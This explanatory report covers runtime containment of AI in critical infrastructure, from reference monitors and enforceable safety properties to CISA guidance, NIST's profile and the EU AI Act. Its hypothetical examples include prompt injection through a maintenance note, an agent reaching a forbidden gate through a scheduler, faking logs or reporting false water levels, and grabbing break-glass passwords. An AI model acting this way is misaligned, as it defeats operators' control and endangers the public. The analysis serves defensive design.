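# Safety requirements for AI in critical infrastructure: enforceable execution boundaries and runtime containment

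## What an execution boundary is and why infrastructure needs one

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly endangers people or halts an economy: electricity grids, water supply, hospitals, transport, communications networks and, more recently, the cloud platforms on which many of the others depend. Operators of these systems are adopting AI for their core work. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time. A faulty model at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, while a faulty AI-enabled controller at a utility might cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a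 person to step in.

Much of the machinery in critical infrastructure is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, treats OT separately from office computing because its performance, reliability and safety requirements are different. Restarting an office server interrupts work for a few minutes, but restarting a controller in the middle of a process can leave a valve in the wrong position.

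"AI" is a broad term here. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published jointly with agencies from six other countries, defines it, as US law does, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That includes both a small program that classifies a pump's vibrations and a large language model. In September 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to call the same technologies "Super Intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the phrase in the title of a later US document usually means AI of any kind.

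### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. Readings travel up the levels and commands travel down. The examples of AI use below are based on a CISA list that includes both established and potential uses.

| Level | What sits there | An example of AI use |
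|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Sensor readings serve as training data for a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate a machine or process | A small pre-trained model inside the controller flags abnormal behaviour |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the supervisory systems behind them | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
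| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office computing and company-wide analysis | A language model or AI agent helps to streamline work between engineering and business staff |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, while language models mostly stay on the business networks and work on data exported from the site. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools or commands as well as giving answers, can break this pattern. If a company runs an agent on its business network and gives it a login to a supervisory system, the agent's commands can travel down through every level to a motor.

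How much harm that can do depends heavily on what the agent may do without a person. At a dam, for example, a spillway gate releases water from the reservoir into the river below. An AI system that advises might forecast the inflow and recommend how far to open the gate, and an operator would then move it. An AI system that acts after approval prepares the command, which is sent once the operator confirms it. An AI system that acts alone sends the command without waiting for confirmation. CISA distinguishes only two kinds of system, passive ones that recommend and active ones that influence control directly, and urges caution with active ones because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

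Approval is the slippery case. If the agent's instructions tell it to ask first, nothing stops the command on the day it fails to ask. If the gate's controller rejects every command that lacks an operator's separate confirmation, the agent cannot skip the step. Two dams could describe their arrangements in the same words, "a human approves every gate movement", and differ completely in what happens when the agent goes wrong. (Even the stronger arrangement depends on a person who actually reads what they confirm, and advice alone can mislead an operator who has come to rely on it.)

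### A sentence in a prompt and a refusal in a controller

An execution boundary is a limit on what an AI system can do, applied by a component outside the AI before an action takes effect. A policy statement is a written rule or instruction that works only if a person or an AI system follows it. A dam can have either or both.

The company writes its policy statement, "the agent must not open the spillway gate," in the agent's prompt, the text that sets out its task. The model processes that sentence along with weather reports, maintenance notes and emails. Training makes the model likely to comply, but it may treat a flood warning as an exception, or an attacker may plant a contrary instruction in a maintenance note, a technique called prompt injection. If either leads the model to issue an "open" command, the command reaches the gate, because the prompt can influence the model's output but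 can't block a command the model has already issued.

The company creates the execution boundary by giving the agent its own account and configuring the gate's controller to reject all gate commands from that account. When the agent sends an "open" command, the controller checks the account, finds no permission for the gate, discards the command and records the refusal. The controller is the enforcement point, the component that allows, changes or refuses an action at the boundary. It refuses the command whether the model misread a report, was compromised by an attack or reasoned correctly.

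An engineer can also test the boundary by sending an "open" command from the agent's account and confirming that the gate stays shut. A deliberate attempt at a forbidden action like this is called a negative test. One such test of the controller is much more informative than one refusal by the model, because the controller's logic does not depend on how the agent's task was phrased, while the model might respond differently to a different wording.

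The controller blocks the agent's command to open the gate even when the reservoir is about to overtop the dam and opening it is the right thing to do, so an operator or some conventional automation must be able to open it. The boundary also doesn't stop the agent from causing harm indirectly. An agent that cannot command the gate might still report a false water level to an operator who can. Policy statements are therefore still useful, because they reduce the number of bad attempts and cover matters of judgement that no controller can test, but an operator shouldn't count them as barriers.

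One might hope to make the AI so reliable that it needs no barrier. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone cannot establish that. Their benchmark is the airliner, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system runs for some number of hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will get through the same number again is only about even. To support the airliner figure, a test would have to run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. (Industrial plants set their own targets, in bands called safety integrity levels, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

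Aircraft still reach the target because engineers understand the design and can give reasons why it contains no dangerous fault. Given that prior confidence, failure-free testing supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test, and operating experience extends the prediction from year to year. Machine learning offers no comparable understanding, because training sets millions or billions of numerical weights and nobody can tell from them why the system behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby propose placing as little trust as possible in the AI and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can assure by conventional means. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to establish confidence in the AI component itself.

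They don't think guards solve every problem. The guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard relies on some of the same technology that isn't trusted to drive the car. Much of infrastructure can use simpler guards. A guard on a water main needs a pressure reading, and the guard on the spillway gate needs only an account name. This advantage shrinks when a guard must judge the condition of a whole network.

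### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that such a user was malicious and already had legitimate access. Keeping outsiders out would not stop that user, so the system had to control what each program could do while it ran.

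The study's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in each cell. For the dam, the agent's row might have "read" under the reservoir level and nothing under the gate. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the checking mechanism as a device for the "containment of programs in execution". This is close to what engineers now mean by runtime containment, which is keeping the effects of a running AI system within set limits, including when it errs or is attacked.

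The mechanism must meet three requirements. First, it must check every action. Anderson reasons that any programs that escape the check become part of the security apparatus and need the same protection and scrutiny as the mechanism itself. At the dam, a maintenance connection that reaches the gate motor without passing through the controller's permission check would escape in this way. Second, the mechanism must resist tampering, since an agent that can edit the check can remove its own restrictions. For example, an agent with the right to update the controller's program could delete the rule about the gate. Third, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for saying that it works in all cases.

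Anderson tested the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was in effect an extension of the user it was working for, so the hardware did not check every action. Nor could the operating system itself serve as the checking mechanism, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

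The same fault can easily arise today. Suppose the agent has no permission for the gate but may submit jobs to a scheduling service that does. The controller accepts the resulting command because it comes from the scheduler's account. Unless the scheduler checks who it is acting for, the agent can open the gate. A second language model that reviews the agent's commands does not meet the size requirement, because nobody can analyse such a model completely. It may still catch errors, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow AI-based guards in a layered defence if simpler guards back them up.

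The size requirement also affects how much testers can conclude from a failed attack. Anderson was unimpressed by "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security remains unknown because the next team might be better. Failed attacks are strong evidence of security only when the mechanism is small enough for testers to know they have tested all of it.

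Anderson also wrote that the concept assumes reliable identification of every user, physical protection of the equipment, protected communications and working hardware. Of these, identification matters most for AI agents. If, for convenience, the company lets the agent log in with an operator's account, the controller will accept the agent's gate commands even though every part of the mechanism is working as designed.

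### What watching and halting can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms that observe a system step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has a record of what the system has done so far, but no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead.

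Write σ for one complete run of the system, which may go on forever, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Schneider shows that a mechanism of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If a finite beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation of that beginning breaks it too.
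3. If a run σ breaks the rule, then some finite beginning σ[..i] already breaks it.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. The term comes from logic and refers to a requirement that a specified bad thing never happens, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

The rule "never exceed 8 bar" qualifies. If the pressure in a pipe goes over the limit, the record up to the first reading above 8 bar proves the breach, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

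The rule "eventually restore supply" does not qualify as an execution boundary. If a district has been without water for six hours, the record doesn't prove a breach, because supply might return in the seventh. The same is true after six days or six months. A run in which the water never returns does break the rule, but no finite part of that run proves it, so a monitor never reaches a moment at which it should halt anything.

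Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property. Schneider's example is access to a shared resource, where "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property but "nobody waits longer than a set maximum" is. "Restore supply within four hours" also qualifies, because a record of four hours and one minute without water proves the breach. A monitor still cannot enforce this rule by halting the AI, because halting it at three hours and fifty-nine minutes does not restore the water. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism of this kind. Basin (2012) refined the theory to overcome several of its limitations, and distinguished actions that a mechanism can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

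Pressure is partly outside the controller's control, which complicates even the 8 bar rule. The controller can refuse the agent's command to speed up a pump, but it can't block a surge from a valve that slams shut elsewhere on the main. To make the limit hold, an engineer has to turn it into rules about things the equipment can control. For example, the controller could refuse any pump speed that could take the pressure above 7 bar, and open a relief valve if the pressure gets there anyway. The rule about pump speeds is stricter than the original and will sometimes block harmless commands.

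Separate monitors combine well. If one enforces the pressure limit and another keeps the agent away from the gate, the two together enforce both rules, so a utility can build its boundary one checkable piece at a time. But stricter rules can always satisfy a safety property, and in the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every action satisfies the property but causes an outage at a water utility. Stopping the AI brings the plant to a safe state, one in which harm is not developing, only if a fallback takes over and keeps the water moving. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual operation.

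## The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control and how much of it can be enforced

CISA published its joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies: the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In a disclaimer near the end, the agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that every action in it is voluntary.

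Although the guidance is voluntary, an operator can use it to build limits that bind the AI. If a utility follows it by installing a device that physically cannot carry traffic into its control network, an AI system outside the network cannot send a command through that device. Containment depends on which of the agencies' requests an operator can turn into an execution boundary.

### What the agencies ask of operators

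The first of the agencies' four principles is to understand AI and how it fails. A model can lose accuracy as the plant changes around it (drift), and a language model can produce a plausible but false reading. For this reason the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

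The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the job, since an established technology may do it as well. In the agencies' example, an operator wants AI to predict failures of industrial generators 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Some of the example's requirements are much easier to check than others. An engineer can measure whether data collection stays within 80% of network bandwidth, but erroneous alarms are only required to be "rare".

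Suppose an operator has 200 generators, two of which will fail in the coming month, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Even if it catches both failing machines, about ten of its twelve alarms will be false. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with how often the real fault occurs, but they don't specify an acceptable ratio.

The guidance is more concrete about system design. Operators should push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no persistent connection into the network. They should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work, so operators should ask vendors what AI a product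 contains, where the model runs and how to switch it off.

Under the third principle, on governance and assurance, the agencies ask operators to test AI on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Under the fourth, on oversight and failsafes, operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, log each component's inputs and outputs, and give the AI a logged identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

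The agencies admit that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that infrastructure requires. The three AI standards they recommend concern the cybersecurity of models and their data. Meeting all three would give an operator some evidence that nobody had tampered with the model, but little evidence that it would close a valve in time. If the AI cannot obtain safety certification, the certified protection has to sit outside it, much like the guards Bloomfield and Rushby propose.

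The NSA (2025) press release condenses the guidance into six key mitigations. Three act on the AI or its effects while it runs: pushing data out to a separate AI system, putting a person into critical decisions, and adding fail-safe mechanisms. The rest are understanding the risks, weighing the benefits and establishing governance, which are sensible steps before buying an AI system but can't block a command.

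### Four tests for a runtime rule

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for deciding which requests a machine should enforce. Koch starts from the observation that a company can satisfy an AI governance framework while its AI agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. Such frameworks describe how people should manage risk, and contain no rules that software could execute. A request is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if it passes four tests:

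1. **The event is observable before execution.** A controller can see a command to raise a boiler's temperature. It can't see that an operator has stopped paying attention.
2. **The rule is determinate.** "No more than 95 °C" leaves nothing to interpret, while "no unreasonable temperature" does.
3. **The intervention is tolerable.** Refusing or delaying the action must not cause more trouble than it prevents.
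4. **Later review would be too late.** If someone can correct a mistake the next morning, an audit may be cheaper than a check on every action.

The first two tests follow from Schneider's result that a monitor can act only on what it has already observed. The other two depend on engineering and cost.

Koch illustrates the method with an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval passes, because the software can check the price before it places the order. Koch assigns the rule that supplier rankings should remain fair, explainable and contestable to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review, because it fails the test: assessing fairness takes judgement.

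A second AI model could instead judge the vague cases. Koch reports that one such safeguard, ToolSafe, reduced harmful actions by agents under attack by 65% on average, which still leaves about a third of them.

Koch describes the work as a position paper, and nobody has yet validated the method on deployed agents. The criteria are rules of thumb that come from office software, where an agent can usually wait while a check runs. A physical process keeps moving during the check, so the third test is harder to pass in a power station than in a purchasing department.

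Koch did not score the joint guidance. Applied to six of its requests, the tests give these results:

| Request | Observable before execution? | Determinate? | Tolerable? | Too late to review afterwards? | How to implement it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push data out and allow no persistent inbound access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI only advises | Yes | Block inbound traffic in network hardware |
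| Keep a person in the loop for active control | Yes, if the controller requires a separate confirmation | Yes for the confirmation, no for the thought behind it | Only if the process can wait | Yes, if the action is hard to undo | Require confirmation on slow processes and preset limits on fast ones |
| Revert to non-AI systems below set thresholds | Yes for an out-of-range command, often no for declining accuracy | Only once the operator chooses numbers | Only with a working fallback | Yes, if the AI controls equipment | Limit commands at runtime and review accuracy regularly |
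| Give the AI its own logged identity | Partly, since the controller sees an account but not who is using it | Yes | Yes, if the equipment supports separate accounts | No for the log, yes for permissions that rely on the identity | Create the account before deployment and check its permissions at runtime |
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | Yes for commands, no for advice that sways an operator | Yes for commands | Yes | Yes | Block commands to safety equipment and train operators |
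| Preserve operators' manual skills | No | No | No | No | Run drills and audits |

Only the request about data flow can be enforced by a machine almost unconditionally. Most of the others can be enforced only in part, so an operator who reports having "implemented" one may have done only the easier part. Human approval has a further limit, because some processes need corrections within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to approve each command. For those processes, people can choose in advance the range in which the AI may act, and the controller can enforce it.

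### Enforcing the requests in plant equipment

Many of the mechanisms needed for these controls already exist. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which five US departments and agencies published in April 2026, covers several of them. Zero trust is a security approach in which a system keeps checking identity and context rather than granting access to anyone merely for being inside the network.

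A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware. A typical design has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical cable and only a receiver on the other side. An AI system outside the plant can receive every sensor reading but cannot send a command back along the cable. Ordinary firewalls can enforce the same rule in software, but people misconfigure them. Even complete separation of the networks can fail if somebody carries a file across on a memory stick, so the guide also recommends strict controls on removable media.

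If an AI system has to control equipment, operators can set read and write permissions on individual data points inside a controller instead of using a data diode, which does not suit this case. An agent that tunes a boiler might be allowed to read several hundred points but write to only one, the temperature setting. This is much narrower than access to the whole controller, and an engineer can test it by trying to write to each of the other points.

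Old equipment often can't do this. CISA and its partners warn that many industrial systems predate modern identity management and keep only minimal logs. They say applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible", and suggest compensating controls above the device level. One option is to put a gateway in front of the old controller to check each command. To meet Anderson's requirement that every action is checked, the gateway must be the only route to the controller.

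The guide also treats emergency access as non-negotiable, because an access rule that locks out an engineer during an accident is a hazard. It suggests "break-glass" accounts, which give broad access for a short time and are closely audited. An AI agent that could read the password to such an account could bypass all its other access restrictions, so the operator has to store the password where the agent cannot reach it.

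### Rewriting a vague request as a testable requirement

The agencies advise operators to return to non-AI systems "if AI system outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds", but do not specify which outputs, which thresholds, or how fast the change should happen. Operators are left to decide these details themselves, and a company could adopt the advice by adding only a line to a manual.

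Koch recommends rewriting any proposed control as a list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In this hypothetical example, a company heats a town by pumping hot water to its buildings, and an AI system chooses the temperature of the outgoing water. A conventional controller can do the same job, though less efficiently, by following a fixed curve that sets hotter water for colder days. The numbers below are invented, and engineers would have to derive real ones from the network's design.

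| Element | Meaning | In the heating network |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The AI, through its own account |
| x | The type of action | Changing the water temperature setting |
| r | What needs protection | The heat supply to the town |
| φ | The condition | The new setting is between 70 and 95 °C and within 2 °C of the current one |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise refuse |
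| ε | The evidence | A timed record of the command, the decision and the resulting setting |
| o | The accountable owner | The head of plant operations |

This is enough for an ordinary permission, but not for a heating network in January. If the controller refuses a purchase order, the company simply doesn't buy anything. If the controller refuses the AI's commands all night, the old temperature setting stays in place while the weather gets colder. Koch's possible decisions are to allow, deny, escalate, log or rewrite an action, and none of them hands a running process to another controller. The full requirement therefore needs a second part:

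*The plant controller must refuse any temperature command from the AI's account that is outside 70 to 95 °C or more than 2 °C from the current setting. After three refusals in an hour, or ten minutes without an acceptable command, it must switch to the fixed curve within one minute and sound an alarm. Only an operator may return control to the AI.*

An engineer can test every clause. A command for 96 °C from the AI's account should leave the setting unchanged, and two more such commands within the hour should trigger the fixed curve. Unplugging the AI should also trigger the curve after ten minutes. If the engineer then tries to restore AI control from the AI's own account, the controller should refuse. Otherwise, a faulty AI could resume control as soon as the fallback took over.

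The rewritten rule is narrower than the original request. An AI that always chose water 4 °C too cool could stay inside every limit while the town's homes slowly lost heat. Koch calls this concern policy fidelity, meaning whether the control preserves the original rule's purpose or replaces it with a misleading shortcut. The heating company could add a rule that raises an alarm when the AI's chosen temperature stays well below the fixed curve for six hours.

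Some performance thresholds can't become runtime rules. When the generator model predicts that a machine will run safely for the next 30 days, the operator may have to wait 30 days to learn whether the prediction was right. The best available check is to compare predictions with actual failures each month.

If the limits are too tight, the controller may switch to the fixed curve every time the weather changes quickly. The company would then lose most of the benefit of the AI, and its staff would want to disable the check. Koch expects people to bypass any runtime safeguard that makes a system unusable.

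### The NIST profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026, NIST began work that could fill part of the gap in standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a guide to managing AI risk in any organisation, and a profile adapts it to a particular setting. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline a profile for critical infrastructure in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a short concept note dated 7 April. They list four stringent requirements that the profile will address: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

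Deterministic behaviour means that the same inputs always produce the same output. Language models don't normally behave this way because their developers usually build in some randomness. Removing it would make a model easier to test, but the model could still give the same wrong answer every time. One of the note's examples suggests a more promising reading. It describes autonomous robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". In this design, the controller that stops the machine is deterministic, so the AI that steers it can be less predictable.

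A system that degrades gracefully loses performance gradually but keeps doing the essential part of its job. The note's example is AI optimisation systems that do this in adverse conditions while alerting their human supervisors. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the process in a safe state. The heating company's fixed curve would serve both aims, since the town would stay warm at a somewhat higher cost. Where stopping is safe, as with many robots, a fail-safe design can cut the power.

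Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to suit legacy equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and to help operators state their requirements in a form suppliers can act on. That last aim could matter a great deal, because small utilities rarely design their own controllers and mostly get what vendors sell. These are still only aims, and the note contains no limits, test methods or acceptance criteria that an operator could use today.

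No draft appears to have followed by early December 2026. On its project page, *Concept Note*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and a discussion group but gives no date for a draft. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note. NIST is also revising the first version of the parent framework. It has moved faster on OT security in general. In September 2026 it released a draft revision of its OT security guide, with new advice on applying zero trust principles, and took comments until 30 November.

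### Building limits in now or waiting for better knowledge

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments must adopt resilience measures now, before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They also see an opportunity in the present boom, because companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb the cost of making systems resilient. Infrastructure that relies on AI also supports it, because AI runs in data centres that need electricity, water and communications. If a utility relied on remotely hosted AI to restore power, a blackout might disable that AI.

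Industrial equipment lasts a long time, which supports their argument for acting early. A utility that buys a controller without separate accounts or point-by-point permissions may have to work around the omission for decades. Specifying those features in the purchase contract would cost much less. The argument is weaker for controls specific to AI agents, because engineers are still learning which of them work.

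The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, has also called for resilience to become a central objective of US policy on AI security. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the group published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Several of its 18 recommendations would help operators use AI to defend their control systems, on the grounds that attackers already use AI to find and target industrial controllers. On this view, rules that kept AI out of OT would also carry a security risk.

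Pendleton and colleagues observe that few guardrails have emerged, and cite an American reflex against regulation. The official US documents on the subject are mostly voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is "intended for voluntary use". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is also voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, creates legal duties.

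There is a serious case for leaving the guidance voluntary. A rule that suits one site can be harmful at another. Requiring a human to approve every AI command would make sense for a dam's spillway gate, but it would disable a controller that has to respond within a second. AI standards are also changing quickly, so a detailed rule might be obsolete before operators finished installing what it required. Voluntary guidance is also easier to agree on. NIST developed its framework through public drafts and workshops, where the people who run the equipment could object to unworkable ideas. If nine agencies with different legal powers had needed to agree on binding terms, they might never have issued the joint guidance.

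These are good reasons not to fix a single temperature limit or approval procedure for everyone, but much weaker reasons not to make each operator set its own limits. A regulator could require operators to define what their AI may command, enforce those limits in a component the AI cannot alter, and show the results of negative tests. The heating company would still choose its own temperatures, and the rule would not depend on the type of AI.

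Such a rule would cost small utilities more than large ones, particularly where old controllers need a gateway. The regulator would also need engineers to judge each operator's choices, because an operator could set its upper limit dangerously high and still pass every test.

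## What law can compel in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring operators to limit their AI and show that the limits hold, but its duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. Montana's legislature considered requiring operators to be able to switch off their AI, but dropped the requirement before passing the bill. US federal officials have no quick, lawful way to cut power to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

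### Which AI systems the European law covers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a lift, a pressure vessel or a medical device, or because of its intended use. The uses listed in Annex III include, under point 2, safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public communications networks. According to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, these systems are listed because their failure could endanger life on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

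Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. A provider outside Europe is covered if it sells there (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A utility that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

A utility can also become a provider unintentionally. If it connects a general-purpose AI agent to its pumps as a safety component, it changes the agent's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original supplier to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the supplier does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into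 a high-risk system. One sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the utility with all the duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

### What counts as a safety component

The July amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component, on which all of this depends. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, user assistance or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

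The provider decides what its system's intended purpose is, so without the exception it could describe a grid controller as an "efficiency optimiser" and avoid the high-risk rules. The exception requires the provider to also consider what happens when the optimiser fails.

The heating network from the previous section is hard to classify. Its AI selects the water temperature to save fuel, which is not a safety purpose. A bad choice on a January night could leave elderly residents in freezing homes, which suggests the system is high-risk. But the plant controller rejects extreme settings and switches to a fixed curve when the AI malfunctions, so a failure of the AI might only waste some fuel.

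The new definition leaves unclear whether such safeguards count in judging how dangerous a failure would be. If they do, vendors and operators gain a legal reason to build execution boundaries, which would be good. But the boundary would also take the AI out of the high-risk class, and the Act's high-risk rules would then require no one to check that the boundary works.

Recital 55 adds a second difficulty by describing the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. So an AI system that balances supply and demand across an electricity grid might fall outside the Act because the grid can't run without it, even though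 its failure could do far more harm than a failed fire alarm. The July exception suggests that the Act does cover such a system, and it should carry more weight because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it.

Official guidance may narrow these gaps but can't close them. The European Commission (2026) drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May, before the new definition became law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

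### Outcomes and processes in the Act's requirements

Five articles contain most of what an infrastructure operator would care about. Some require the finished system to have a property that an inspector could look for, while others require somebody to carry out and document a process. The July amendment did not change the wording of any of the five.

| Article | Main demand | Outcome or process? |
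|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks, adopts measures against them, and tests the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Process: the provider chooses the thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 12: logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Outcome: an inspector can run the system and read the log |
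| 14: human oversight | People can monitor the system, override its output, and stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Outcome, but with no time limit, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate" |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs at an appropriate level and withstands errors, faults and attacks | Outcome, but with no figure attached |
| 26: deployers' duties | The operator follows the provider's instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it, suspends it if it presents a risk, and keeps its logs for at least six months | Mostly process, apart from the duties to suspend the system and keep the logs |

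Article 14 is the Act's closest provision to runtime containment. It requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This is better than requiring only an off switch, because a provider whose AI moves a spillway gate must consider what happens if someone presses the button when the gate is half open.

A stop button is weaker than an execution boundary because it works only after a person notices that something is wrong. Article 14 also doesn't specify how fast the stop must work. A stop that takes ten minutes might be fast enough for a heating network but too slow for an electricity grid. The provider has to work out the time limit from the process involved, but a provider that never does so could still cite its stop button as evidence of compliance.

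Article 12 has a similar gap because it requires the AI system to be capable of logging but does not require a separate component to produce the log. If a compromised agent writes its own log, the record may be complete and kept for six months but still be false. The gate controller's own record of refused commands would be much better evidence, and Article 12 does not prevent an operator from keeping one.

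Under Article 15, robustness measures "may include" backup and fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. A provider could satisfy the article with a duplicate AI server that takes over when the first one crashes. The duplicate would protect against broken hardware, but if both servers run the same model, it would not protect against the model's errors.

None of the five articles requires a component outside the AI that refuses forbidden commands. Such a component would be a sensible way to satisfy Articles 9 and 15, and an operator could be legally bound to install one through the provider's instructions for use. For example, if those instructions require operators to connect the AI only through a controller that rejects settings above 95 °C, Article 26 obliges the operator to take technical and organisational measures to follow them. This depends on providers writing precise instructions,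 but they have a commercial reason to write vague ones, because every added condition makes the product harder to sell.

Providers also check their own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, the European Union currently designates outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as remote identification. A company that makes an AI system to protect a water supply does its own assessment and declares that the system conforms. Authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The threat of fines deters violations, but enforcement mostly happens after something has gone wrong.

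The open wording, like voluntary guidance, can be defended on the grounds that no single response time or error rate would suit every site. European lawmakers intended technical standards to supply the detail, but as of late 2026 those standards are overdue.

### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main product regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

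The reasons for the delay are fair. Without it, vendors would have had to show an "appropriate" level of robustness in August 2026 with no agreed way to measure it, and some countries would have had no authority to ask for the evidence. But the delay does more harm in infrastructure than elsewhere because of how the amended Act treats older systems.

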